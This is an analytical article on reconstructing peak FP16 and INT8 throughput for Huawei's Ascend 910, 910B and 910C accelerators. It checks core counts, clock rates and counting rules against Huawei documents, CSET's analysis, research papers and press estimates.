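# Establishing peak specifications for AI accelerators without complete public datasheets

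## What a peak specification is and how it is calculated

An AI accelerator is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks. Its peak specification, or peak throughput, is the number of operations it could perform each second if every arithmetic unit included in the count were busy on every clock cycle. Makers give the figure in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) or, usually for integer arithmetic, in TOPS (trillions of operations per second). The American company Nvidia publishes a table of peaks for each product. Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the Ascend line, has published some of its figures late, some only in part, and some under counting rules that changed between generations, so outside analysts have had to reconstruct them.

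Governments want a peak figure for regulating chips because it doesn't depend on who owns a chip or what program runs on it. US export rules multiply the peak by the bit length of the operation to get a "total processing performance", and proposals for limits on computing power between states count stocks of chips as multiples of one Nvidia H100. Any error in the peak carries over into both calculations. The peak doesn't predict how fast a chip will run a real program, because real programs leave units idle, and two chips with the same peak can take quite different times to do the same job.

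### Why accelerators multiply matrices

To produce each output number, a layer of a neural network multiplies each number in an input list by a learned weight and adds up the products. When the layer handles many lists together, it multiplies two tables of numbers, or matrices. Multiplying a table of B rows and D columns by one of D rows and F columns takes about 2 × B × D × F operations, because each of the B × F results needs D multiplications and nearly as many additions. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, an online textbook by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a deep-learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

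Matrix multiplication suits specialised hardware. Doubling the side length of two square matrices increases the arithmetic eightfold but the data to fetch only fourfold, so a chip can fetch a number once and use it many times. Jouppi, presenting Google's TPU accelerator, said that a grid of 256 by 256 multiplying cells reuses each number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation by more than a factor of ten. Such a grid also needs very little control logic.

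Huawei's equivalent is the cube core, the part of each Ascend "AI core" that multiplies matrices. It multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices in one clock cycle. The result has 256 entries, each the sum of 16 products, so the core performs 4,096 multiplications with their additions per cycle. A vector unit beside it handles element-by-element work, such as applying a function to every number in a list.

### The formula and the first Ascend 910

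The calculation has three terms:

peak = operations per cycle per core × active cores × clock rate

A multiply-accumulate, which is one multiplication plus the addition that follows it, conventionally counts as two operations. Where a maker publishes the number of arithmetic units, the operations each performs per clock cycle and the clock speed, anyone can multiply them to check the peak figure. Modal, a cloud-computing company, does this for the H100's ordinary 32-bit units, multiplying 132 processor blocks by 128 units per block, two operations per unit per cycle and a top clock of 1,980 MHz. The result is 66.9 TFLOPS, compared with the 67 TFLOPS Nvidia advertises.

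The first Ascend 910 takes a little more digging. At its launch in August 2019, Huawei (2019) advertised 256 TFLOPS in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format, and 512 TOPS in INT8, which uses 8-bit integers. That summer the chip's designers, Liao, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *DaVinci*, had shown slides with two of the three terms: 32 cores, and 4,096 FP16 multiply-accumulate units in each, or 8,192 operations per cycle. They gave no clock rate for the cores. The slides do mention 2 GHz, but that is the speed of the network connecting the cores, and a reader who put it into the formula would get twice the right answer. The missing term comes from TechInsights, a company that analyses semiconductors, which puts the core clock at 1.0 GHz. So:

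32 cores × 4,096 units × 2 operations × 1.0 GHz = 262,144 billion operations per second, or 262 TFLOPS

The advertised 256 is the same number divided by 1,024 instead of 1,000. Huawei's engineers were evidently counting in steps of 1,024, as programmers do with memory. Rounding could also explain the chip figure, since the slides list a core that performs 8,192 billion operations per second as "8TFlops", and 32 times 8 is 256. But it would not explain why another slide multiplies 2,048 chips by 256 TFLOPS and gets 512 petaFLOPS, when dividing by 1,000 would give 524. The gap is 2.4 percent for one chip and nearly 5 percent for the cluster, where the division happens twice.

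The formula also holds for the smaller Ascend 310. TechInsights reports that it has two cores of the same design as the 910's, running at 500 MHz. That gives a peak of 8.2 TFLOPS, close to Huawei's rating of 8.

### Choices that change the figure for the same silicon

Nvidia's H100 has two valid peak figures for FP16, one twice the other. Nvidia lists the SXM version, the one for large servers, at 1,979 TFLOPS, with an asterisk indicating that this figure assumes sparsity. If a set share of the values in a matrix is zero, in a pattern the hardware can recognise, the chip skips those multiplications but Nvidia still counts them as performed, which doubles the rate. A network with ordinary, full matrices gets only the dense peak, 989.5 TFLOPS. AMD's product page *Supercharging AI and HPC* therefore halves Nvidia's numbers before comparing them with AMD's own. Nvidia's table also contains the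 number 989, but as the sparse figure for TF32, a slower format, so someone copying from the table could mistake it for the dense FP16 peak.

The number format, or precision, changes the result just as much. Each multiplying unit in the first Ascend 910 can perform one FP16 multiply-accumulate per cycle or two in INT8, so the chip's peak is 256 TFLOPS in FP16 and 512 TOPS in INT8. On the H100, the sparse peak in 8-bit formats is 3,958 trillion operations per second, four times the dense FP16 peak. An analyst cannot assume that every chip doubles its rate in INT8, though. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, lists the same rate for INT8 and 16-bit work on Google's TPU v3 and v4, and a doubled INT8 rate only from the v5 generation.

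Some formats have no native peak. The cube cores of the Ascend 910A, a first-generation model, cannot multiply 32-bit matrices directly. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) approximates one such multiplication with three in FP16, so it takes a third of the chip's FP16 peak of 256 TFLOPS, about 85 TFLOPS, as the ceiling. It reports reaching 65.3 TFLOPS, or 77 percent of peak. With an FP16 peak of 262 TFLOPS, the same run would be at 75 percent. Any uncertainty in the peak therefore carries over into utilization, the share of the peak that a program achieves.

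A peak specification also depends on what counts as one chip. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component, which may hold several dies. The distinction hardly matters for the first Ascend 910. Liao and colleagues show eight dies in its package, but only one contains AI cores. Of the others, four are memory, one handles input and output, and two are dummies that even out the mechanical load. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the later Ascend 910 used in Huawei's CloudMatrix system has two identical compute dies, each with 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, so its peak per die is half its peak per package. The same problem arises with Google's chips, because engineers treat the two cores of a TPU v4 as one accelerator and those of a v3 as two, according to *How To Scale Your Model*.

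Counting the vector units makes a smaller difference to the peak. In the first Ascend 910, each core's vector unit adds 256 operations per cycle to the cube unit's 8,192, so including them would raise the peak from 262 to 270 TFLOPS, about 3 percent. Huawei left them out of that chip's peak, but CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that the company counted them for the next generation, the 910B. Part of the advertised gain therefore came from a change in which units Huawei counted.

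Chips of the same design can also have different peaks. Makers switch off some cores, often because they are faulty, and sell the dies in grades, or bins, with different core counts and clock rates. The full H100 die has 144 processor blocks, according to Nvidia (2022); the SXM version has 132 of them active and the PCIe card has 114. Nvidia's datasheet rates the two at 1,979 and 1,513 TFLOPS, both sparse. The card has 86 percent of the SXM version's active blocks but only 76 percent of its peak, which implies that Nvidia rated it at a clock 11 or 12 percent lower. Scaling the peak by block count alone would give about 1,709 TFLOPS for the card, which is 13 percent too high. Huawei also sold the Ascend 910 in different bins. CMC Microsystems lists a server with eight 910s at 2.56 petaFLOPS, or 320 TFLOPS each, which is faster than the version Huawei launched.

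The clock is the least stable of the three terms because a chip raises and lowers it as it runs. Makers tend to use the highest value. AMD calculated the peaks of its MI325X accelerator at 2,100 MHz, the "peak boost engine clock". A lower, sustained clock would give a proportionally lower peak. AMD warns in the manual for its profiling software, *System Speed-of-Light*, that a theoretical maximum based on the top clock may be unrealistic for some workloads.

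### Peak and delivered throughput

Memory bandwidth is a common reason that programs fall short of even a correctly stated peak. Xue and colleagues divide the 910A's peak of 256 TFLOPS by its memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second and get about 213, the number of operations the chip must perform per byte fetched to keep the cube cores busy. Large matrix multiplications can reach that ratio. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers element by element and adding up the products takes only half an operation per byte, so memory alone would limit this chip to 0.6 TFLOPS, about a quarter of one percent of its peak. The shape of the data also matters. *Ascend to Science* (2026) describes the cube core as fast only when the work comes in regular blocks with enough arithmetic per byte.

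On favourable workloads, chips fall only modestly short of their claimed peak. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that the H100 and its successor, the B200, reach around 80 to 85 percent of it, and that TPUs get closer to 95 percent. AMD now publishes different figures for different purposes. In *Completing the GPU Performance Picture*, Masters (2026) distinguishes the theoretical peak from a "max-achievable" rate, which is the best a chip sustains over a range of matrix sizes, and a "typical attained" rate, which is measured over a representative set of sizes that the testers fix in advance.

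Chips' relative performance on whole training jobs can differ from what their peaks suggest. Liao and colleagues credited Nvidia's V100 with 120 TFLOPS, less than half the Ascend 910's 256. Yet TechInsights reports that the 910 was only 9 percent ahead of the V100 in Huawei's own single-chip test on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and 25 percent ahead in a test on a language model. Peaks understated the 910's performance relative to Nvidia's later A100. The 910 had about 82 percent of the A100's peak but, in clusters of 512 chips, achieved about 90 percent of its ResNet-50 training score. Software and networking affect such results, and the formula for peak performance includes neither.

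### Which evidence reaches which term

When a maker leaves a term out, analysts have several places to look, and most of them lead to only part of the formula.

| Evidence | Operations per cycle per core | Active cores | Clock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's documents | Often, in architecture papers and slides | Often, by model | Sometimes; usually the highest rated value |
| Teardown (opening and imaging the chip) | At best by comparison with a known core | Cores present on the die, but not how many are switched on | No |
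| Measurement on a running chip | By inference from the best throughput and the other two terms | Yes, if the software exposes them | Yes, under the conditions of the test |
| Leak | Rarely; more often a finished peak | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Third-party database | Rarely; usually a finished peak | Sometimes, copied from elsewhere | Sometimes, copied from elsewhere |

The highest throughput measured in a test is a lower bound on the true peak, and a poorly written program gives a low one. An estimate in a database may look like a manufacturer's specification.

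When analysts have no evidence for a value in the peak calculation, they assume one. *Survey of Machine Learning Accelerators* (2020) stated its assumptions for two chips. It calculated the peak of Goya, a chip for running trained networks, from the size of the multiplying array and a clock of 1.5 GHz, which it took as typical of that manufacturing generation. The maker of the Cerebras CS-1, a processor the size of a silicon wafer, had released no clock, precision or performance figures. The survey assumed 2 GHz and one FP16 multiply-accumulate per cycle in each of 400,000 cores, which gives a peak of 1.6 petaFLOPS. If the real clock were 1 GHz, the peak would be 0.8 petaFLOPS.

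Matching an advertised peak does not prove that the terms in the calculation are right, either. For the first Ascend 910, a 1.0 GHz clock gives 256 TFLOPS if one TFLOPS is counted as 1,024 GFLOPS, but a 0.977 GHz clock gives the same figure if it is counted as 1,000. A separate source for the clock, or an error like the one in Huawei's cluster slide, is needed to tell which is correct.

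## Ascend 910 and 910B: specifications rebuilt from technical documents

CSET, which tracks more than 180 AI chips from over 30 Chinese designers, reconstructed the specifications of Huawei's first Ascend 910 and its successor, the Ascend 910B, from Huawei's technical documentation for the chips and the documentation of more than 20 server products that contain them. It did not open the chips or run programs on them. The 910B first appears in this documentation in October 2022, and CSET doubts that Huawei marketed it to outsiders before early 2023.

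For most models, CSET could find the number of active cores, the clock rate and the peak performance. Once the operations per cycle are known, any two of these numbers determine the third, so if one is wrong, multiplying the cores, clock rate and operations per cycle usually gives a result that doesn't match the listed peak.

### Model names

Huawei's names are easy to confuse. The first generation has five models, which CSET writes as 910 A, 910 A Pro, 910 A Premium, 910 B and 910 B Pro. (Huawei puts the letter last, as in "910 Pro A".) The second has at least four: 910B1, 910B2, 910B3 and 910B4. So a "910 B" with a space is a first-generation chip with 30 to 32 active cores, while a "910B" without one is a second-generation chip with 20 to 25. A March 2022 version of the documentation for one Chinese server, the Zhaohan RA5900-A, lists a choice of the 910 A, 910 B or 910 B Pro. A reader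 who overlooked the space would conclude that the second generation was in servers seven months before it first appears in the files.

The name "910B", without its final digit, is also ambiguous. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "910B" with 24 cores and a peak of 376 TFLOPS in FP16. The "910B" in *Ascend to Science* has 20 cores and a peak of 294.9 TFLOPS. The two chips are different bins, and part of the difference in peak comes from different rules about which units to count.

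For the first generation, Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution* (2021), a sales brochure, lists a 32-core training card at 256 TFLOPS and a "Pro" version at 280. It lists a rack of 64 chips at 20.48 petaFLOPS, which is 320 TFLOPS per chip. If all three versions have 32 cores, each performing 8,192 operations per cycle, their clocks must be about 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 GHz.

CSET bases its comparison of the two generations on the 320-TFLOPS figure but gives little support for it. It names the 910 A Premium as the fastest first-generation chip but found no performance figure from Huawei for that model. The brochure mostly fills this gap, although its figures are inconsistent. Huawei puts a full cluster of 4,096 chips at "up to 1 EFLOPS", or a million TFLOPS, but at 320 TFLOPS each, 4,096 chips would reach 1.31 million. The cluster total fits the 256-TFLOPS version, so Huawei apparently took the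 rack's peak from one version of the chip and the cluster's from another.

### The formula for the 910B

CSET calculates the peaks of the second generation as follows:

peak = 8,704 operations per cycle per core × active AI cores × clock rate

The figure of 8,704 is the sum of the first 910's 8,192 for a cube unit and 256 for each of two vector units. A 910B core has one cube core and two vector cores, a layout that *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025) also describes.

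That sum assumes Huawei did not widen the vector unit between generations. *Ascend to Science* supports the assumption. It lists a combined 32-bit (FP32) peak of 9.2 TFLOPS for the vector cores of a 20-core 910B, which matches 40 vector cores × 128 operations per cycle × 1.8 GHz. A vector unit that performs 128 operations per cycle on 32-bit numbers would normally perform 256 on 16-bit ones.

| Model | Active cores | Clock (GHz) | Calculated peak (FP16 TFLOPS) | Peak listed by Huawei |
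|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1 | 25 | 1.85 | 402.6 | 400 |
| 910B2 | 24 | 1.8 | 376.0 | 376 |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 (listed as 1.65) | 313.3 | 313 |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 (1.5 in some documents) | 287.2 | 280 |

The calculated peaks of the first three models are within 1 percent of Huawei's. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei employees, gives the same 400 and 376 for the 910B1 and 910B2. *Ascend to Science* provides some outside support for the 910B1's clock. It lists 378.9 TFLOPS for the cube cores of a 25-core Ascend die, which matches 25 × 8,192 × 1.85 GHz.

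Anyone who installs Huawei's programming tools can also read the core counts in the configuration file for each chip model. The sample file in Huawei's *图内AI Core和Vector Core全局核数配置*, a manual page on limiting the cores a program may use, lists 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores. An English manual from Huawei gives the same numbers. Neither sample names the chip, but *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 and 48 for the 910B2. The Chinese page also reproduces a log from April 2025 in which the software cuts a request for 24 cube cores and 100 vector cores to that chip's maximum of 20 and 40, the counts of a 910B3 or 910B4.

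CSET believes that Huawei later reduced the 910B1 from 25 active cores to 24, and it lists the two versions separately. It found no peak figure from Huawei for the 24-core version. The formula gives 386 TFLOPS if the clock is unchanged. In 2025, Chen and colleagues still listed the 910B1 at 400 TFLOPS, the figure for 25 cores.

### Finding errors in the documents

The clearest error concerned the 910B3. Huawei's documentation listed its clock as 1.65 GHz, the same as the 910B4's. The two chips also had the same number of cores and operations per cycle, so their peaks should have matched, but Huawei listed 313 TFLOPS for the 910B3 and 280 for the 910B4. CSET recalculated the 910B3's peak using the 910B2's clock of 1.8 GHz, got 313, and concluded that the listed clock was a mistake.

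A wrong core count probably doesn't explain the mismatch, since the chip would need 21.8 cores to reach 313 TFLOPS at 1.65 GHz. The 20-core chip in *Ascend to Science* also points to 1.8 GHz, because 20 × 8,192 × 1.8 gives its cube peak of 294.9 TFLOPS. The exact match suggests that this peak was calculated from the core count and clock, not measured, so it is better evidence of Huawei's specification than of the chip's actual performance.

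CSET's correction for the 910B4 is less certain. Some documents list its clock as 1.5 GHz and others as 1.65 GHz. The formula gives 261 TFLOPS at the lower clock and 287 at the higher one, and CSET chose 1.65 GHz because 287 is closer to the listed 280. A peak of exactly 280 would require a clock of about 1.61 GHz, which no document lists. Huawei may have divided by 1,024, as it evidently did for the first Ascend 910, which would turn 287.2 into 280.5. But the same division would turn the 910B3's 313 into 306, so Huawei would have had to calculate the figures for two models of the same chip differently. The documents alone leave the 910B4's peak uncertain by 2 or 3 percent.

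As with the first 910, a matching peak does not confirm the core count or clock speed behind it, because 24 cores at 1.8 GHz give the same 376 TFLOPS as 25 cores at 1.73 GHz. The core counts in Huawei's configuration files are therefore useful.

### What Huawei began to count

The fastest Ascend 910 has a peak of 320 TFLOPS and the fastest 910B has 400. CSET attributes 40 of the 80 TFLOPS increase to a higher clock rate, 20 to the additional vector unit in each core, and 20 to Huawei's decision to start counting vector operations. CSET calculates that the 910 would have had a peak of 340 TFLOPS if Huawei had counted its vector operations too. The real improvement would then be 60 TFLOPS, or 75 percent of what Huawei advertised.

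There is good evidence that Huawei began counting vector cores in its peak figures with the 910B. Without them, the formula gives 354 TFLOPS for the 910B2 and 295 for the 910B3. Huawei's listed peaks of 376 and 313 are both about 6.25 percent higher, which matches what two vector units add to a cube unit. Cube operations alone account for the first 910's entire advertised peak. The inference depends on Huawei's stated clock speeds. If the 910B chips ran 6.25 percent faster than the documents indicate, the cube cores alone would produce the listed peaks.

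CSET's three-way split, however, is inconsistent with the published parameters. CSET attributes 40 TFLOPS to vector units, half because Huawei added a vector unit to each core and half because Huawei started counting vector units. But all the vector units in a 910B1 contribute only 25 cores × 512 operations × 1.85 GHz, or about 24 TFLOPS.

| Source of the increase | CSET's split | Calculated from the published parameters |
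|---|---|---|
| Cube cores: higher clock, fewer cores | 40 (credited to the clock) | 59 |
| Beginning to count one vector unit per core | 20 | 12 |
| Adding another vector unit per core | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 80 | 83 |

The totals differ because the formula gives 403 TFLOPS for the 910B1 and Huawei lists 400.

CSET apparently got its figure of 340 TFLOPS for the older chip by mistakenly applying the throughput of a core with two vector units to a chip that has one per core. Multiplying 320 by 8,704 and dividing by 8,192 gives exactly 340, while the recount with one vector unit gives 330. A more powerful first-generation vector unit would not explain the 340 either. It would have to perform 512 operations per cycle, and if the 910B had two such units, the 910B3 would reach 332 TFLOPS, well above its listed 313.

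The 40 TFLOPS that CSET attributes to the higher clock also obscures a large loss from the reduced core count. If the 320-TFLOPS chip had 32 active cores, its clock was about 1.22 GHz. Raising the clock to 1.85 GHz alone would have increased the peak to 485 TFLOPS. Cutting the cores from 32 to 25 lowered that by 106 TFLOPS, leaving 379 TFLOPS from the cube cores.

After this correction, the accounting change explains about 10 of the 80 TFLOPS in the advertised increase, and hardware explains the other 88 percent or so. CSET was still right that the improvement was smaller than it looked. The peak for matrix multiplication alone rose from 320 to 379 TFLOPS, or 18 percent, compared with the advertised 25 percent. CSET's own comparison of 340 with 400 also gives 18 percent, because it includes two vector units on both sides. If Huawei had counted 1,024 GFLOPS per TFLOPS in its figure of 320,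 the older chip's peak would be 328 and the gain only 16 percent. By any of these measures, the gain is small compared with Nvidia's, whose dense FP16 peak roughly tripled between the A100 and the H100.

Whether a peak figure should include vector operations depends on what the figure is for. CSET cites a paper by Huawei's designers, according to which the computing units work in parallel, so a program could in principle use all of them at once. CSET suggests that Huawei left the vector units out of the first-generation figure because machine-learning software could not address them separately. Huawei's manual is consistent with this explanation. On first-generation training products, a programmer can set only the number of AI cores, while the 910B's product line has a separate setting for vector cores.

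The vector cores add little to matrix multiplication, because the cube cores do the multiplying. *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* also explains that the 910B's cube and vector cores can exchange data only through main memory or the shared cache. The ceiling for matrix work on a 910B2 is therefore 354 TFLOPS. Chen and colleagues nevertheless list 376, which includes the vector cores, in a row labelled "Tensor Core", Nvidia's name for its matrix units, beside 312 for the A100. Those figures give the Huawei chip a 21 percent lead, which falls to 13 percent if only matrix units are counted on both chips.

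The choice of peak also affects calculated utilization. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 91 TFLOPS for their matrix-multiplication software across about 80,000 matrix shapes. That is 24 percent of the 376 TFLOPS they take as the peak, but 26 percent of the peak for the cube cores alone.

### Which number formats each generation supports

The 910B added support for BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wider range of values than FP16 at lower precision. Developers of large models favour it because it makes training more stable. Liao and colleagues listed only FP16 and INT8 for the first-generation cube unit, and INT8, FP16 and FP32 for the vector unit. For the 910B's cube core, *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026) lists INT4, INT8, FP16, BF16 and FP32. Chen and colleagues give BF16 the same peaks as FP16, 400 TFLOPS on the 910B1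 and 376 on the 910B2.

In INT8 the 910B, like the first 910, runs at twice its FP16 rate, which gives 800 TOPS for the 910B1 and 752 for the 910B2. FP8 is not among the listed formats for either generation, and Yang and colleagues state that the 910B2's hardware does not support it. An estimate that includes a separate FP8 peak for a 910B therefore describes a capability the chip does not have natively, although INT8 fills much the same role in inference.

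The 910B can also multiply 32-bit matrices directly, which the 910A could not. *Ascend to Science* gives the cube cores of a 20-core 910B a peak of 73.7 TFLOPS in FP32, a quarter of the FP16 rate, and 147.5 in HF32, a format whose speed falls between the two. Chen and colleagues give the 910B2 94 TFLOPS in FP32, which appears to be its FP16 peak of 376 divided by four. That peak includes the vector cores, which lose only half their speed in FP32, so dividing the total by four gives too low a figure. Adding the two types of core separately gives about 100 TFLOPS, 88 from the cube cores and 11 from the vector cores, so 94 matches neither the cube cores alone nor the whole chip.

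### How far the documents can be trusted

Specifications give the number of cores a customer can use, which may be lower than the number on the die. CSET offered two explanations for the drop from as many as 32 active cores to at most 25, and the documents fit both. The die may still have had 32 cores, with manufacturing defects forcing Huawei to switch many of them off. Or Huawei may have designed a smaller die to get more chips from each wafer. In CSET's example, removing six cores of 5.7 square millimetres each from the first 910's compute die would shrink it from 456 to 422 square millimetres and raise the number of dies per wafer from 120 to 131. CSET added that Huawei had also enlarged the shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes, which would use up some of the space saved.

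The technical documents also do little to establish who made the chips. CSET attributed the 910B to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, but Taiwan's TSMC made large quantities of it for Huawei's shell companies, according to a later think-tank report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

Even a stated core count can mislead. Documentation for the fastest version of the 910C, the successor to the 910B, first listed 50 cores and later 24. CSET inferred that Huawei had reduced the chip to the level of a 910B. But *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes the 910C as a package with two dies of 24 cube cores each, so the later documents may have counted only one die.

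Huawei's papers give different figures for the 910B's memory bandwidth. CSET found a maximum of 1,600 gigabytes per second in technical documents, and Zhou and colleagues use about the same value. Chen and colleagues list 1,800 for the 910B1 and 910B2, but according to CSET, the chips have four memory stacks of a type limited to 410 gigabytes per second each, for a maximum of 1,640. Memory bandwidth isn't part of the formula for peak throughput, but the discrepancy shows that tables in papers by Huawei researchers can contain errors.

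The larger weakness is that most of this evidence comes from Huawei, which has an interest in the result. Server makers presumably copy the chip figures Huawei gives them. Chen and colleagues work at Huawei, and both Zhou's and Yang's teams include Huawei staff. When five such documents give 376 TFLOPS, the figure may come from a single specification sheet.

The core counts deserve more confidence than the other figures because Huawei's own software uses them to divide up work, and customers would soon run into trouble if the files listed cores that did not exist. The clock rate has no comparable check. Huawei could have listed a rate that the chip sustains only briefly, or only under light load, and CSET's arithmetic would still have been correct.

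## Ascend 910C: why published peaks run from about 708 to 805 TFLOPS

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's flagship accelerator from 2024, has two compute dies, each similar to a 910B. Published FP16 peaks for the whole package run from about 708 to 805 TFLOPS, and the chip is equally fast in BF16. Most of the spread depends on how many working cores each die has and whether the figure includes the vector cores.

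The formula for the 910B needs only one more term:

peak = 2 dies × active AI cores per die × operations per cycle per core × clock rate

An AI core performs 8,192 FP16 operations per cycle if only its cube core counts, and 8,704 with its two vector cores.

| Active cores | Clock (GHz) | Cube cores only (TFLOPS) | Cube and vector cores (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 1.8 | 708 | 752 |
| 2 × 25 | 1.85 | 758 | 805 |

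No source publishes this table. It assumes that the 910C runs at the clock rates of the 910B2 and the 910B1, which have 24 and 25 cores, because none of the papers discussed below gives a rate for the 910C. On this assumption, a 910C has the peak of two 910B2s or two 910B1s. Counting the vector cores adds 6.25 percent and using the better bin adds 7 percent, for a total gap of nearly 14 percent.

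### Huawei's two peaks for one chip

The fullest description of the 910C is in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow about a system of 384 of these chips. Each package has two dies, each with 24 cube cores and 48 vector cores, and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. The paper puts peak dense FP16 or BF16 throughput at about 376 TFLOPS per die, or 752 per package, but does not specify which units this includes. A peak of 376 TFLOPS per die implies a clock of 1.8 GHz if the vector cores are included and 1.91 GHz if they are not.

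Another Huawei paper, *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), indicates that the cube cores alone peak at about 707 TFLOPS rather than 752. It presents a program for the attention step of a language model, in which the model relates each new token to the earlier ones. On chips of the type used in CloudMatrix384, the program reached 614 TFLOPS, which the paper gives as 86.8 percent of the theoretical maximum. That maximum must be about 707 TFLOPS, the figure for 48 cube cores at 1.8 GHz without any vector cores. If the cube cores alone could reach 752, the same run would have been at 81.6 percent.

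The timings in *AMLA* also support this figure. In the longest test, the chip processed 96 requests at once, each with 128 attention heads, two new tokens and a context of 16,384 tokens. The paper's formula gives 2 × 128 × 2 × 16,384 × 1,088 operations per request, where 1,088 is the combined length of the two lists of numbers the model handles for each earlier token. The batch takes 876 billion operations, and the chip finished it in 1,427 microseconds, a rate of 614 TFLOPS. For the other eleven timings, dividing the rate by the listed utilization gives peaks between about 705 and 710 TFLOPS.

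This result also helps explain the peak of the 910B2, which Huawei lists at the same 376 TFLOPS with the same 24 cores. A clock of 1.91 GHz could have produced that figure without counting any vector cores, but that is now unlikely unless the two chips' figures follow different counting rules.

Huawei employees published two peaks for the same chip about three months apart, in papers that share an author. Both peaks are valid, but 708 TFLOPS is the better one for matrix multiplication, because the vector cores do not perform it. The choice of peak can change a comparison. The CloudMatrix384 paper reports 65.4 percent utilization for its attention program, slightly below the 66.7 percent it lists for a program on Nvidia's H800. Huawei's percentage is based on a peak that includes the vector cores. Excluding them would raise it to 69.5 percent, slightly above Nvidia's.

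### An INT8 peak with a misprint

The CloudMatrix384 paper gives the package's INT8 peak as 1,054 TFLOPS in the introduction and 1,504 in the results tables. This chip runs INT8 at twice the FP16 rate, so 1,504 is the expected figure, and the paper's results confirm it.

Huawei tested how fast the system could read prompts with the language model DeepSeek-R1, and divided the tokens per second by the chip's peak to get its efficiency. The headline result is 6,688 tokens per second per chip, or 4.45 per TFLOPS. Dividing the first by the second gives 1,503, so Huawei must have used a peak of about 1,504 TFLOPS. With a peak of 1,054, the efficiency would have been 6.35. The 6,688 is a projection that assumes work is spread perfectly evenly among the dies, but the ordinary run gives the same peak, since 5,655 tokens per second divided by 3.76 is 1,504.

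The method also works when an author gives efficiency without the peak used to calculate it, but it recovers only the peak the author assumed. Here that peak includes the vector cores, because 48 cube cores alone would reach only 1,416 TOPS in INT8 at 1.8 GHz. Using that figure would raise the efficiency from 4.45 to 4.72 tokens per second per TFLOPS.

Halving the introduction's 1,054 would give an FP16 peak of 527 TFLOPS, 30 percent below Huawei's figure. But a reader could catch the misprint by dividing 6,688 by 4.45, both of which also appear in the introduction.

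The chip's name is also ambiguous. The first version of the CloudMatrix384 paper, from June 2025, uses "Ascend 910C", but a later version uses only "Ascend 910", the name of the chip Huawei launched in 2019. *AMLA* also uses "Ascend 910" throughout. Its result of 614 TFLOPS would be more than twice the 2019 chip's peak of 256 TFLOPS. The two dies, with 48 vector cores on each, identify the chip as the 910C.

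### Why 376 and 378.9 are different figures

*Ascend to Science*, a July 2026 paper from Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, lists a third technical figure, 378.9 TFLOPS in FP16 for each die of a 910C. This is within 1 percent of Huawei's 376, so the two could be roundings of a single specification.

The laboratory's figure counts only the cube cores, on a die with 25 of them, and matches a clock of 1.85 GHz. Huawei's figure counts both cube and vector cores, on a die with 24 AI cores at 1.8 GHz. The two figures are nearly equal because Huawei's lower core count and slower clock reduce the peak by 6.6 percent, while including the vector cores raises it by 6.25 percent. When both figures count the same types of core, the laboratory's is 7 percent higher. For the whole package, the peaks are 758 and 708 TFLOPS with the cube cores alone, or 805 and 752 TFLOPS with the vector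 cores included.

The laboratory's other figures are consistent with the same 1.85 GHz clock. It lists a peak of 11.8 TFLOPS in FP32 for the 50 vector cores on each die, and 50 cores × 128 operations per cycle × 1.85 GHz is 11.84 TFLOPS. This close match, like the one for its 910B figures, suggests that the authors calculated the peaks rather than measuring them.

So the 910C probably comes in at least two bins, as the 910B does. None of these papers shows how many of each Huawei has sold. An analyst totaling the computing power of a large stock of 910Cs would do better to use 708 or 752 TFLOPS, depending on the counting rule, because those figures belong to the version in Huawei's main product. Using 805 for every chip would give a total 7 percent higher than 752 would.

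### The estimates of 800 and 780

By mid-March 2025, before Huawei's paper appeared, the outside analyst Lennart Heim had posted that he expected the 910C to reach about 800 TFLOPS in FP16. The technology site Wccftech, reporting on his post, described the chip as "basically 2x Ascend 910B chips connected". That accounts for the number, which is twice the 400 TFLOPS Huawei lists for the fastest 910B, the 910B1. The formula gives 805 because Huawei rounded the 910B1's peak down from 403.

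Heim's estimate was reasonable, since it matches the 25-core bin with vector cores counted and is 6 percent above the 752 TFLOPS that Huawei later published for the 24-core bin. It became less reliable as others repeated it. Wccftech changed his expectation to "it is claimed", without saying who claimed it. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C Takes on NVIDIA as China’s AI Race Heats Up* (2025) took the figure from Wccftech, added "reportedly", and said the chip was nearly 80 percent as fast as the H100. That ratio is 800 divided by the H100's dense peak of 989.5 TFLOPS. Counting only the cube cores of the 24-core bin, it would be 72 percent.

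EvoKernel's online database entry *昇腾 910C* marks the same 800 TFLOPS as "厂商声称" ("claimed by the manufacturer"), but Huawei's papers give 752 or imply 707. The entry also lists 64 AI cores, which would give about 1,000 TFLOPS at 1.8 GHz and would need a clock of about 1.44 GHz to give 800. It lists four memory stacks, but Huawei describes eight. The entry is therefore unreliable, even though its total is close to a plausible value.

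The figure of 780 TFLOPS comes from an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, published in April 2025, two months before Huawei's paper. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) put the full system at 300 petaFLOPS of dense BF16. Dividing that by 384 chips gives 781 TFLOPS. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which reports on the analysis, lists 780 per chip.

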